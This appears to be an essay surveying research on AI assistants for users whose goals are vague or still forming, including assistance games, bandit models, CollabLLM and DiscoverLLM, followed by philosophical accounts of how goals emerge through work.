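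*Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* tested the approach in 200 runs, each with a *simulated user*, a program that plays the designer. De Peuter and Kaski then ran a separate implementation 75 times, also with simulated designers, and compared it with four alternatives. The first was having no assistant. The second watched the designer for a while, inferred her reward function and took over. The third asked her to compare trips before taking over. The fourth did most of the planning but handed control back when it was unsure.

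The advising assistant produced significantly better trips than all four from 18 interactions onwards. A version that could also change the itinerary was ahead from eight interactions. Modelling the bias also helped, since assistants that assumed every designer was anchored, or that none was, did significantly worse after 11 interactions. In Aalto University's news article *Next-gen AI designers won't crush human creativity*, De Peuter estimated that the assistance saved about a third of the designer's effort in the simulated task. He expected it to suit repeated work such as drug design, since building the necessary models costs too much for a one-off project.

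De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to the designers' ability to ignore bad advice. Their simulated designers could do this well because each already had a complete utility function and compared every suggestion with it. A person who is still deciding whether she wants museums may accept a poor suggestion or reject a good one. The assistant's model of the designer also had the same structure as the simulated designer itself. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not test what happens when that model is wrong.

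*Toward AI Assistants That Let Designers Design* treats the designer's utility function as something that evolves, but doesn't say whether its own inference allows for such a change. De Peuter and Kaski's version doesn't allow for it. Each simulated designer has one set of interests for the whole run, and the assistant keeps the same set of guesses about those interests, changing only the weight it gives each guess. If a designer's interests did change, the assistant would have to treat her new choices as a series of mistakes, or as signs of other interests she had held all along.

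The utility function also leaves out the museum limit from the first example. It counts an hour in a fifth museum as adding as much enjoyment as an hour in the first, so the assistant has no guess in which five museums are too many. The guesses also cover few of the goals that the function can express. If the designer either likes each of twenty topics or doesn't, there are more than a million possible combinations, and a thousand guesses cover at most about one in a thousand of them. De Peuter and Kaski found signs of this gap late in the runs, when the methods they tested assigned high probability to guesses about the designer's interests that were still wrong.

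### A building assistant in Minecraft

Earlier studies of assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether the approach could work with far more, using a Minecraft-like game in which an assistant helps a person build a house. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and the number of possible goals exceeds 10⁴⁰⁰. At the start of each episode, the game draws a finished house from a dataset and shows it only to the person. The person and the assistant both gain a point for each block that brings the building closer to that house and lose a point for each block that takes it further away.

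An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method learned to do almost nothing, because most blocks that an untrained assistant places or breaks are wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues developed AssistanceZero, a method that separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts rewards and the human's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible plans. The researchers tested the assistants in 1,000 episodes, using houses absent from the training data and a simulated human that had learned to build by imitation.

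| Builder | Human's place and break actions | House completed | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated human alone | 200 | 70.8% | none |
| With the standard method | 203 | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| With the best-tuned standard method | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| With AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The simulated human did 21% less work with AssistanceZero and finished more of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested it with real people, who needed significantly fewer actions than when building alone and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. This is stronger evidence than the day-trip results because the assistant had to respond to how people actually build.

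This method can spare the user repeated corrections, but it assumes they already have a fixed plan. In one example, the assistant built the walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the excess. This was right because the player was following a finished plan, so the extra blocks could only be errors. But someone designing a house as they build it might remove a block to see whether a window would look good there. An assistant that assumed a fixed plan might lower the whole wall before they had decided.

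### Learning what to ask

Watching what a user builds is slow when one question would settle the matter, but users only answer so many questions, so the assistant has to choose them well. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, from October 2026, defines a question's value as

value of a question = expected value of the best result after the answer − expected value of the best result now

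Suppose a user asks for a picture of a family having breakfast. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the wood of the table probably matters more than the food. A question about the food may remove as much uncertainty as one about the table without improving the result.

The researchers trained a language model on detailed descriptions of photographs. They hid between 1 and 15 details from each description and turned the rest into an ordinary request. A simulated user could see the full description and answered the assistant's questions, but volunteered nothing. The assistant's reward was the share of hidden details it recovered. With one question per hidden detail, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of them, and the same model without this training recovered 27.7%. When they couldn't ask questions, the trained assistant recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the training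 had improved its questions rather than its guessing. The training worked less well when assistants could choose how many questions to ask. They tended to stop early, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

The researchers then tested the assistant with 76 people over 456 rounds. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered questions until they chose to stop or reached 15. They answered an average of 2.81 questions with the trained assistant, compared with 4.90 with the untrained one, and the resulting images were somewhat closer to the photograph. The questions and answers were longer, so people read and wrote more in total, but the rounds took less time.

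All participants could look back at the photograph whenever they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this gave participants a "stable target", and that uncertain or evolving preferences need further experiments. For example, someone who wants a picture for a story she is still writing has no photograph to refer to.

### Museums or outdoors

An invented calculation shows how an assistant that assumes a fixed goal handles a change of mind. Suppose the assistant considers only two possibilities, that the user wants museums or that she wants to be outdoors, and starts with even odds. She picks an option that matches her goal four times as often as one that doesn't. Each choice then multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of the goal it matches. After five museum choices, the odds for museums are

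4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1

If she now decides she wants to be outdoors, her next five outdoor choices only bring the odds back to even, and the assistant needs a sixth before it favours outdoors.

The obvious fix is to let the goal change. Suppose the assistant assumes a 10% chance, before each choice, that she has switched from one goal to the other. Older evidence then counts for less, and five museum choices produce odds of only about 27 to 1. Allowing for another possible switch before her next choice lowers the odds to just under 7 to 1, and one outdoor choice then divides them by 4.

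| Choices so far | Goal assumed fixed | 10% chance of change per step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 museum | 1,024 to 1 for museums | 27 to 1 for museums |
| 5 museum, 1 outdoor | 256 to 1 for museums | 1.7 to 1 for museums |
| 5 museum, 2 outdoor | 64 to 1 for museums | 2.6 to 1 for outdoors |
| 5 museum, 6 outdoor | 4 to 1 for outdoors | 26 to 1 for outdoors |

Two outdoor choices in a row now lead the assistant to conclude that the user has switched, even when she hasn't. A user who still wants museums picks an outdoor option one time in five, so she has about a 27% chance of doing so twice in a row over her next ten choices. Assuming a lower rate of change would make this error rarer but would slow the assistant's response to a real change. The right rate depends on how often people change their minds during this sort of work, which may be impossible to infer from the choices alone.

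Asking the user a question can help with this trade-off. Suppose a plan that suits her goal earns 10 points, any other plan earns nothing, and asking a question loses 1 point. After her first outdoor choice, the assistant that allows for change puts the chance that she wants outdoors at about 37%, so a reliable answer is worth about 3.7 points and it should ask. The fixed-goal assistant puts that chance at less than 0.5%, and it wouldn't calculate that a question is worth asking until her fourth outdoor choice. Assuming a fixed goal therefore makes the assistant slow to ask as well as slow to change its plan.

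### Where inference works and where it misreads

Inference suits a goal that the user already has but hasn't stated. The user who has known for years that two museums are enough makes choices that reflect this limit from the start, and she can tell the assistant about it when asked. The Minecraft players who had a finished house to copy and the participants who had a photograph to describe were in much the same position, and inference helped them in both studies.

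If the user has a goal he hasn't discovered yet, inference can still converge on it, but his early choices are guesses about what he wants. A model that assumes he knows his own utility function gives those guesses as much weight as a choice he makes after reading a full draft, so it needs to be extended to users who are still learning their own tastes.

The architecture walk is a worse fit. Its planner would also have made five museum choices, so the assistant, comparing only the two goals on its list, would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 for museums over outdoors. But she was choosing interesting buildings, and an assistant that went on to recommend an excellent collection in a dull office block would have misunderstood her. Adding architecture to the list would help by the afternoon. In the morning, she did not yet have any of the goals on the list, and a boat trip could still have sent her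 to the river.

A defender could reply that *θ* could describe how the user responds to what she sees, rather than the goal itself. For example, she will pursue buildings if a draft shows her the power station and the river if it shows her the boat. That description might be stable and true from the start, so an assistance game could include it. But the assistant would then need evidence about days she never planned, and its belief would have to include how its own first suggestion affects what she ends up wanting. Knowing that she would be equally pleased with either day doesn't help the assistant choose which one to show her.

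## Help the user discover what they want

The man who answered "five, maybe?" had a limit of two museums but didn't know it yet. An assistant that infers his goal from his choices has to wait until he discovers the limit. It could instead choose what to show him so that he discovers it sooner. Researchers who take this view still assume, as the inference methods do, that the user's tastes are fixed, but they drop the assumption that the user knows those tastes.

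### A learner and an assistant

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) expresses this view mathematically. In its example, a robot helps someone organise a desk while she tries out layouts to see what works. The robot will learn the wrong preferences if it assumes she likes each layout she tries, but if its model accounts for her experimenting, it can show her a layout she would never have tried.

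Their model extends a standard problem called the *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machine. Someone faces several options, called *arms*, and picks one in every round. Each arm pays a random reward with a fixed average, which she can only learn about by trying the arm. A round spent on a worse arm costs her the gap between its average and the best arm's average. The sum of these losses is her *regret*:

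regret after *n* rounds = (*m* − *μ*(*a*₁)) + (*m* − *μ*(*a*₂)) + … + (*m* − *μ*(*a*ₙ))

where *μ*(*a*) is the average reward of arm *a*, *a*₁ is the arm played in the first round, and *m* is the average of the best arm. If the best arm averages 0.7, ten rounds on an arm that averages 0.5 add 2 points of regret.

In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, going by the arms played so far and what they paid.
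2. The assistant hears the suggestion and plays either that arm or another one.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant played and what it paid. The assistant never sees the reward.

The assistant has to judge the arms from the user's suggestions alone, and those suggestions depend on what she has experienced. But unlike an observer in inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant also controls what she experiences next.

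Someone who already knows what she wants is easy to help in this model. If she makes random slips but still asks for the best arm more often than any other, the assistant can play whichever arm she has requested most. The chance that a worse arm leads the count shrinks exponentially as requests come in, and Chan and colleagues proved that the expected regret therefore stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. If she asks for the best arm 80% of the time and for an arm that is worse by 0.2 the other 20%, their formula puts that limit at 1 point. A person learning alone can't do as well, because regret in an ordinary bandit problem grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

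The same rule works in the long run for anybody who ends up asking for the best arm most often, but only in the weak sense that the average regret per round falls to zero. Chan and colleagues call this *consistency*. The rule fails for a person who is still learning and stops too soon.

### The rainy boat trip

Suppose somebody goes out every Saturday and chooses between a museum, which she knows well, and a boat trip, which she has never taken. The museum is always worth 0.5 to her. The boat is worth 1 in good weather and 0 in bad. The weather is good 70% of the time, so the boat averages 0.7. She is a *greedy* learner, who always asks for whatever has been better on average so far, and she chooses the boat if the two are tied. She is curious, so she starts with the boat.

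With probability 0.3, it rains. Her average for the boat is then 0, so she asks for the museum the next Saturday. The assistant has now heard one request for each option and lets the latest request break the tie, so they go to the museum. Going there can't change her opinion of the boat, so she asks for the museum again the week after. The majority for the museum grows, and the pair loses 0.2 every Saturday from then on. The probability of getting stuck at the museum is at least 0.3, because bad weather a little later can sometimes have the same effect.

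On her own she would get stuck even more often, because she would drop the boat the first time bad trips outnumbered good ones. That happens with probability 3/7, or about 43%. In some cases where the boat starts well, the majority rule keeps her from getting stuck, but it doesn't help if the first trip is wet.

Chan and colleagues used a similar two-option problem, with one value known and the other unknown, to prove that following a greedy learner's most frequent request can fail permanently. Once she and the assistant both choose the known option in the same round, they stay there, and there is a real chance of this happening when the other option is better. A learner's mistake stops her from collecting the evidence that would correct it, so her mistakes don't average out like the random slips in the formula for a noisily rational user.

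The assistant can repair this by exploring on her behalf. Suppose it books the boat on Saturdays 10, 20, 40, 80 and so on, whatever she asks for. If the weather is good on Saturday 10, her average for the boat rises to 0.5 and she starts requesting it again. On Saturday 18 her requests for the boat equal those for the museum, and the assistant switches to the boat. If it rains on Saturday 10, she gets another trip on Saturday 20. The forced trips never stop, so her averages eventually come close to the true values. But the trips also get rarer, with only seven in the first 1,000 Saturdays, so the average weekly loss from them falls to zero. Chan and colleagues proved that a schedule of this kind makes the pair consistent whenever the person most often asks for the option with the best average so far.

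That guarantee is modest. It doesn't limit how many Saturdays the pair wastes first, and it lets the assistant overrule a clear request, which a real user might not accept.

### Poor learners who are easy to help

A person who learns well doesn't always make a better partner. Suppose the museum also either succeeds or fails, half the time each, and the user follows a crude rule called *win-stay, lose-shift*, asking for the same thing again after a good day and for the other after a bad one. Alone, she leaves the boat after 30% of trips and the museum after 50% of visits, so she never settles on either. In the long run she spends 62.5% of her Saturdays on the boat and keeps losing an average of 0.075 a week.

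An assistant that knows her rule can tell from each request how the last outing went. If they took the boat and she asks for it again, she enjoyed it. The assistant knows as much as if it could see the rewards, so it can run the best available bandit strategy while she keeps switching. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair can then match the lowest regret any learner could achieve. Someone who averages over all her outings may ask for the boat after either a good trip or a bad one, so her requests are sensible but much less informative.

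They also put a lower bound on how much her requests have to convey. If the assistant picks the wrong one of *N* options with probability at most *f*, her requests so far must carry at least

(1 − *f*) × log₂ *N* − 1

bits of information about which option is best, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. With four options and an error rate of 10%, that comes to 0.8 bits. No amount of clever inference gets round this, so an assistant facing a user who reveals little has to change what she reveals, perhaps by changing what she tries.

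In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) found that an observer who only watches a learner can infer more about her tastes when she explores more. The smallest error the observer can guarantee in estimating an option's value shrinks with the square root of the number of times she tries it, so four times as many tries halve the error. The learner's regret, meaning the reward she loses by trying worse options, is therefore useful to the observer. Exploration alone isn't enough, because if she tries everything at random for a fixed period and then commits to a favourite, her choices show which option won but not how much better it was. De Peuter and Kaski cite Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that a person's biases can make her behaviour more informative about what she wants, and that an assistant with the wrong idea of those biases can infer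 her wishes badly.

### What a wrong model of learning costs

Chan and colleagues tested the theory in simulation, with four arms and 50 rounds. Each arm gave a reward of 1 or 0, with a randomly drawn probability. They trained one assistant for each of several simulated people and also tried each assistant on the people it wasn't trained for. The table gives the change in total reward compared with having no assistant.

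| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant expects this kind of learner | Assistant expects someone who already knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with occasional random picks | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms she is still unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

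An assistant that assumed the learner already knew what she wanted was worse than no assistant in four of the five cases. When the assistant had the right model of the learner, the win-stay, lose-shift player did almost as well as the best unassisted learner, with a regret of 3.5 against 3.2. The near-optimal learner had little to gain from help and did slightly worse with it, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the assistant.

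An approximate model of how a person learns may be good enough. The assistant trained for the first kind of person in the table also helped the next three. But the assistant trained for the near-optimal learner reduced the reward of four of the five, so it is not safe to assume that the user is learning if that means overestimating how well she learns.

In another version, the assistant had to choose in each round between picking an arm itself and letting the person pick. It learned to try the arms evenly so that she could get to know them, then watch what she chose, then stick with her favourite. An assistant trained for somebody who already knew the best arm skipped the first step. For the day trip, the assistant would similarly show the user several different days before inferring anything from her choices.

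All of these simulated people were simple programs, which Chan and colleagues list as a major limitation. The gains can also be small. A follow-up, *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021), simulated a risk-averse person and let the assistant see which class of reward she received, but not what it was worth to her. When the risky option was better, the assistant raised the average return from 81.98 to 84.12, which was not statistically significant. When the safe option was better, correcting her caution lowered the return from 161.41 to 159.18, a statistically significant difference.

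The bandit model also needs a list of arms, each with a fixed average reward, and many rounds to try them in. Someone writing a short story has no such list, and she may write it only once.

### CollabLLM

Language models can show a user something she hasn't thought of, but the usual training, which rates one response at a time, doesn't reward them for it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, rated each response by where the conversation went next. During training, a second language model plays the user and carries the conversation on for a few turns after each candidate response. The response then gets the average score of these simulated continuations:

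score of a conversation = success at the task + engagement − length penalty

A program or another language model measures success by comparing the final result with a reference, such as a published article or the correct answer to a maths problem. A language model rates engagement from 0 to 1, and the length penalty is at most 1. When a user asked for code to split a text file into words, the ordinary model immediately gave code that also deleted common words, which the user had not requested. CollabLLM asked about the details first. The immediate answer scored higher when a judge rated single responses, but CollabLLM's response scored higher when the evaluation looked two or three turns ahead.

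Wu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. The best trained version solved 16.5% of the maths problems, up from 12.5%, and 14% of its programs passed their tests, up from 11%. These scores are low because the model is small and the problems are hard. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the ordinary model. But it also asked more often when it didn't need to, answering clear questions directly only 72% of the time, compared with 90% for the ordinary model.

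In a study with 201 people who wrote blog posts, stories or personal statements, satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM and the work took 10.4% less time. One participant liked CollabLLM's habit of "making you think of things you never thought of", which sounds like discovery, although the training didn't aim at it. The simulated user in training works towards a finished article and can answer questions about it, so it already has a goal that it just hasn't stated.

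### A tree of intents

*DiscoverLLM* changes the simulated user so that some questions have no answer yet. In its opening example, a user asks for an essay in "a unique tone" about a hard lesson. When the assistant asks what kind of tone, she doesn't know. She finds a very emotional draft too much and a cooler one too distant. She realises only after seeing both that she wants to reveal something personal while keeping her feelings in check.

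The simulated user holds a set of *intent trees*, each running from a vague wish to specific ones. "Includes an animal" might branch into "includes a pet", and that into "includes a cat" and "is set indoors". To build the trees, the researchers take a finished work, such as a story, and have a language model list the specific requirements the work meets. The model then makes this list vaguer in several steps and arranges all the versions from general to specific. Each work yields an average of between five and six trees, with about 27 intents in total.

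Each intent is undiscovered, emerging or discovered, and the user can state only the discovered ones. If "pet" is discovered and "cat" isn't, she can ask for a different kind of pet but can't say which. She can only hint at an emerging intent, for example with "maybe a smaller animal?". If all her intents are undiscovered, she can only complain that the subject doesn't feel right.

The user discovers an intent if the assistant produces a draft that satisfies it or directly raises it as a possibility, provided she has already discovered the vaguer intent above it. For example, a poem about a cat helps her, but asking "what type of pet?" doesn't.

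Seeing related alternatives also helps users discover an intent, because people learn from seeing what they don't want. Every intent has a randomly drawn threshold between 0 and 1, and each related alternative the assistant shows adds 0.25 towards it. If the threshold for "cat" is 0.6, a poem about a dog, one about a rabbit and one about a parrot bring the total to 0.75, and "cat" moves from undiscovered to emerging. Showing the three poems one at a time takes three turns, but offering them together takes only one, so it is worthwhile to offer several options at once when the user is vague.

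### The reward and the training

The assistant's reward for a response is

reward = number of newly discovered intents − length penalty

Length is counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The first 250 carry no penalty, and each further token subtracts 0.001 from the reward, up to a total of 1. A 650-token response that uncovers two intents therefore scores 2 − 0.4 = 1.6. Because the penalty stops at 1, a response that uncovers one intent scores at least 0, however long it is.

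The researchers built simulated users from 500 works in each of three fields: creative writing, technical writing and drawings in SVG, an image format written as code. The training then had up to three steps:

1. Two existing language models, one of them under instructions to explore, both answered the user at every turn. The conversation continued from the answer with the higher reward. The researchers trained their own model to imitate the resulting conversations.
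2. They trained it on pairs of answers from the same turn, to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. This technique is called direct preference optimisation.
3. For one of their two base models, they added reinforcement learning on the model's own answers.

The table shows the percentage of the simulated users' undiscovered intent that each model uncovered in five turns. The scores leave out intents that every model or no model uncovered. The Llama version had the first two steps of training, and the Qwen version had all three.

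| Model | Creative writing | Technical writing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 38.2 | 49.1 | 45.6 |
| Llama, told to help users discover intents | 37.7 | 43.6 | 40.0 |
| CollabLLM, built on Llama | 37.3 | 45.8 | 43.0 |
| Llama with discovery training | 42.4 | 49.0 | 51.6 |
| Qwen | 35.2 | 40.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen, told to help users discover intents | 39.0 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen with discovery training | 45.2 | 48.2 | 48.7 |

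On all three tasks, both trained models beat their prompted counterparts, and the trained Llama also beat CollabLLM. The margins range from under 2 points to nearly 12. But the trained Llama did no better than plain Llama at technical writing. Prompting Llama to help users discover their intents made it worse, because it then mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The researchers blame CollabLLM's results on the same habit.

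This comparison is somewhat unfair to CollabLLM, since open questions fail under the simulated user's rules. The researchers therefore also tested the models with Wu and colleagues' kind of simulated user, who knows the whole goal from the start. Over 50 articles, the discovery-trained model's final documents scored 0.274 on textual overlap with the target, compared with 0.214 for CollabLLM and 0.239 for plain Llama. CollabLLM thus did worse than the model without extra training in a version of its own test. These results suggest that the advantage of discovery training doesn't come only from its simulator's rules, although both tests share the weaknesses of simulated users.

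Uncovering more intents didn't always produce better work. In creative writing, the trained Llama's final stories satisfied 28.4% of the most specific intents, compared with 30.0% for plain Llama. The trained Qwen model improved on this measure, but it too satisfied less than 40% on every task. On ten travel plans, the study's closest task to the day trip, the version of Llama that did best in creative writing uncovered 54.7% of intents, compared with 57.8% for plain Llama. A version trained without the imitation step uncovered 63.2%.

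### When to offer options and when to refine one

Design researchers distinguish *divergent* work, which generates possibilities, from *convergent* work, which develops one of them. An assistant diverges when it offers three settings for a story and converges when it revises the draft in the setting the user picked.

To see how the models combined the two, the researchers classified every turn of the Qwen creative writing conversations and looked at runs of three turns. Plain Qwen converged on all three turns in 91% of the runs. In one conversation, a user wanted a story about a corporate fugitive who turns out to be the chief executive, and said vaguely that the setting and technology weren't right. Plain Qwen kept adjusting details of the same story. The trained model offered three distinct versions, and the user recognised that she wanted a cyberpunk setting and stolen technology.

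Constant divergence is no better. After the imitation step alone, the model offered options or asked questions three times in a row in 43% of the runs. A language model acting as judge gave it 90.4 out of 100 for interactivity, but it uncovered slightly less than plain Qwen (34.9% against 35.2%), so an assistant can seem very collaborative without helping the user discover more. The version with all three training steps mixed divergence and convergence most evenly and uncovered the most.

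The tree explains part of this, because users can't discover a specific intent until they have discovered the vaguer one above it. A user who has just realized that she wants a pet in the poem benefits more from exploring pets than from seeing new subjects. In technical writing, too much variety did harm because the trained model kept varying the conventions that articles share, which have to be in place before anything else.

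### Seventy-five writers

The researchers then recruited 75 people to write a story, a poem or a personal essay with either plain Qwen, Qwen with the instructions, or a discovery-trained Qwen. They did not include CollabLLM in this study, so their claim to have improved on it is based on tests with simulated users.

Of the people who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for plain Qwen and 72% for the prompted version. If the groups were of equal size, with 25 people each, the lead over plain Qwen amounts to one person. The timing of the ratings is more encouraging, because satisfaction with the trained model was already high at the third turn, while the other groups needed more turns to get there.

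In their comments, some people felt that the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming or rather standardised, and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust. Deleting an idea is a serious fault when the user's goal is still forming, because they may not yet know how good the idea is.

### Questions, examples and explanations

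A shopping study provides better evidence that people need something other than questions. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and questioned each about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. Participants could answer, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. All of them needed examples or an explanation at least once. They went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

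The three responses match a distinction from economics. Buyers can say what they want from a *search* feature, such as price, when asked. For an *experience* feature, they need to see examples before they can say. They don't know enough to judge a *credence* feature, such as lug depth (the depth of a boot's tread) for a new hiker who has never heard of it. The features in each group varied from person to person, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of things to ask about.

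The study counted any written preference as a success. It didn't check whether people would have stuck to it, or how many would have written one if the researchers had simply asked again. The percentages therefore show that people could state a preference after the help, but not that they had found out what they wanted.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five language models as shopping assistants for simulated buyers who had all three kinds of feature to work out. Given a buyer's full preferences at the start, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time. When it had to help the buyer work them out over up to five turns, the buyer ended up with the right item in 27.6% of cases. No model scored above 56% in any category with this task, though newer models may do better. The models failed because they asked plenty of questions and showed examples but gave almost no explanations,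 and because they tended to describe only the features of an item that the buyer had already mentioned. Giving complete descriptions instead raised one model's success rate from 36% to 46%.

Some buyers failed to pick the right item even when the assistant recommended it. For clothes, GPT-5.2 included the right item among its five recommendations 65% of the time, and the buyer chose it 56% of the time. Helping a user discover her tastes therefore also helps her judge the assistant's recommendations.

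### Intents that stay and intents that were there all along

*DiscoverLLM* and *Beyond expert users* both assume that users never abandon a preference once they have found it. *DiscoverLLM* checked this assumption against its 75 conversations and found a real reversal in four (5.3%). For example, one writer moved from fantasy to something grounded in reality, and another from free verse to rhyme. The paper adds that allowing for reversals would only make a hard task harder.

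The figure is probably too low for most creative work. A language model flagged possible reversals and the researchers checked only the flagged conversations by hand, so if the model missed a reversal, the researchers missed it too. They also treated a user who picked one of the assistant's suggested directions and then asked for another as browsing rather than changing her mind. That is reasonable, but it makes an assistant that offers more options seem to cause fewer reversals. The tasks were also short, at about 15 minutes each. If one conversation in 19 contains a reversal and the same rate holds for each quarter-hour of longer work, a five-hour project has about a two-in-three chance of at least one.

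The reward also has a gap here, because it counts only the intents a user gains. An assistant gets no reward for helping a user see that she should drop one. After the user who said "two, I mean it" became interested in the town's history, the assistant would still have to act as if both limits held.

The other assumption, that the intents exist before the conversation, is harder to test. The simulated user can't test it, because the researchers derive every tree from a finished work and so put the intents there themselves. A tree built from the architecture walk would contain old buildings, a swimming pool and a power station. An assistant that suggested a day on the river would get partial credit at best, although the real user would have been just as pleased with it.

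The trained behaviour could still suit her. During training, many simulated users open with equally vague requests but turn out to want different things, so the assistant learns to offer varied options and develop the ones people respond to. That is a sensible way to treat someone who hasn't decided what she wants. But the score no longer makes sense, because she has no hidden list of intents for the assistant to uncover.

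The writers' comments could describe either finding a taste or acquiring one. One person who used the prompted version of Qwen said that its options "triggered thoughts and ideas of my own". Even the remark that the trained model anticipated what someone was thinking is ambiguous, because people who have just accepted a good suggestion may feel that they were already about to think of it. The researchers accept that the assistant has more influence over what users come to want if they have no initial direction.

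## Accept that the goal is made in the work

If the user on the architecture walk had no hidden list of intents, an assistant can't help her by uncovering one. Several philosophers and theorists have argued that unformed goals like hers are ordinary.

### Acting before the goal exists

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote about "designing without final goals" in later editions of *The Sciences of the Artificial*, first published in 1969. He suggested that design goals serve to prompt activity, which then produces new goals. Designers can't foresee how people will use a building or a city decades later, so they are really producing a starting point for the next round of decisions. New experiences also change the standards by which people judge the results. Simon compared this to painting in oils. The painter puts down a patch of colour, gets a new idea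 from the changed pattern on the canvas, and paints the next patch with that idea as her aim.

Because foresight is limited, nobody can write out a final goal in advance, but this would be true even if the goal were fixed and merely hidden. A painter with fixed tastes would also respond to each new pattern, discovering at every step what she had liked all along. Simon's stronger conclusion, that the goal is made in the work, depends on his other premise, that experience changes the standards themselves.

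James March, an organisation theorist who had worked with Simon, built on that premise. In his 1971 essay *The Technology of Foolishness*, he identified three articles of faith about decisions: that purposes exist before choices, that people must act consistently, and that they should calculate the likely effects of their actions rather than rely on intuition or tradition. March thought that people often don't set goals before they act, and that telling them to do so is poor advice, because someone who does only what her present goals justify will rarely have the experiences that could give her better ones. She sometimes needs to do things for no good reason and treat her goals as hypotheses.

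Suppose a furniture maker who likes dark, polished wood spends a week making chairs from plywood offcuts, even though nothing he currently likes would lead him to. By Friday he has become interested in showing how a chair holds together, and he has started to see polish as a way of hiding the joints.

March argued in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978) that a rational choice involves two guesses, one about uncertain consequences and the other about the chooser's own future preferences. On the day trip, the user has to guess whether it will rain and whether she will still want to be indoors at two o'clock. Better forecasting can help with the weather, but it helps less with her preferences if they are still forming, because what she wants at two o'clock may depend on which plan she picks.

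*Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* opens with a student who asked March whether the procedures of decision theory might make people's choices worse. The eight-museum plan shows one way this could happen, since the user had to give ratings before seeing a full day to rate.

Starbuck (2013), in *James Gardner March*, credits March with very important insights but notes that his articles rely on casual observation rather than systematic research. The articles make it plausible that goals can follow action, but they don't establish how often this happens. *March and the pursuit of organizational intelligence* (2020) concludes from his work as a whole that organisations need both rational procedures and "sensible foolishness".

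### Making a vague end specific

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means, not ends. The philosopher Aurel Kolnai disputed this in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). Different means have their own merits and drawbacks, so choosing between them can force people to decide how much each of their ends matters. Suppose a town asks an architect for a welcoming library. A glass front would let passers-by see the people inside, but it would put the reading desks in full sun. The town now has to decide how much it cares about comfortable reading, which it left out of its brief.

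In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, from the mid-1970s, David Wiggins observed that people tend to start with a very vague want, such as "an interesting holiday", and have to work out what would satisfy it before they can look for ways to get it. The town has the same difficulty with "welcoming", which could mean that visitors can see friendly faces from the street, or that nobody asks them why they have come. An engineer can calculate how much heat comes through the glass but not which of these the town meant, and the town may have meant neither.

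Henry Richardson called this process *specification* and gave rules for it in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). A specification adds detail to an end, such as where, when, how or for whom, and whatever satisfies the detailed version must also satisfy the original. People can choose between specifications by asking which fits best with their other ends. A library whose readers are visible from the street might suit the town's wish for a livelier square but strain its heating budget.

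Specification describes the architecture walk well. From the start, the user had a vague end, a good day out. A good day among interesting buildings was one version of it and a good day on the river would have been another, but the end itself gave no reason to prefer either.

Adopting a new end is different from specifying an existing one. Suppose the town decides halfway through that the library should also commemorate a street the council once demolished. The memorial is a separate end if the town would keep it even if it did nothing to make the building more welcoming. The change still looks like a specification, because every welcoming library with a memorial is a welcoming library. An assistant can judge a glass front by whether it makes the library welcoming, but it can't use the original brief to judge the memorial.

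### Working towards a value

It is harder to explain why anyone would work towards an end they don't yet value. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) presents this as a dilemma adapted from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a new value follows from values the person already has, she is only working out the implications of who she was. If it doesn't, she may change, but the change isn't her own doing.

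In Callard's account, a person has an imperfect idea of who she is trying to become, and her efforts succeed or fail by that later self's values. Causation still runs forwards in time, from her present desires and ideas. Callard calls this process *aspiration*. It differs from joining a gym to get fitter, because someone who does that already understands why fitness is worth having.

One of Callard's examples is a student in a music class who wants to appreciate music but doesn't yet. She promises herself chocolate for listening a bit longer. She also wants a good grade, but would refuse one that brought her no closer to appreciating music. Callard says the student acts on a *proleptic reason*, which has one side that appeals to her now and another she will fully grasp only later. In the related chapter *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that learning to value something in this way can't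 be understood as satisfying values one already has.

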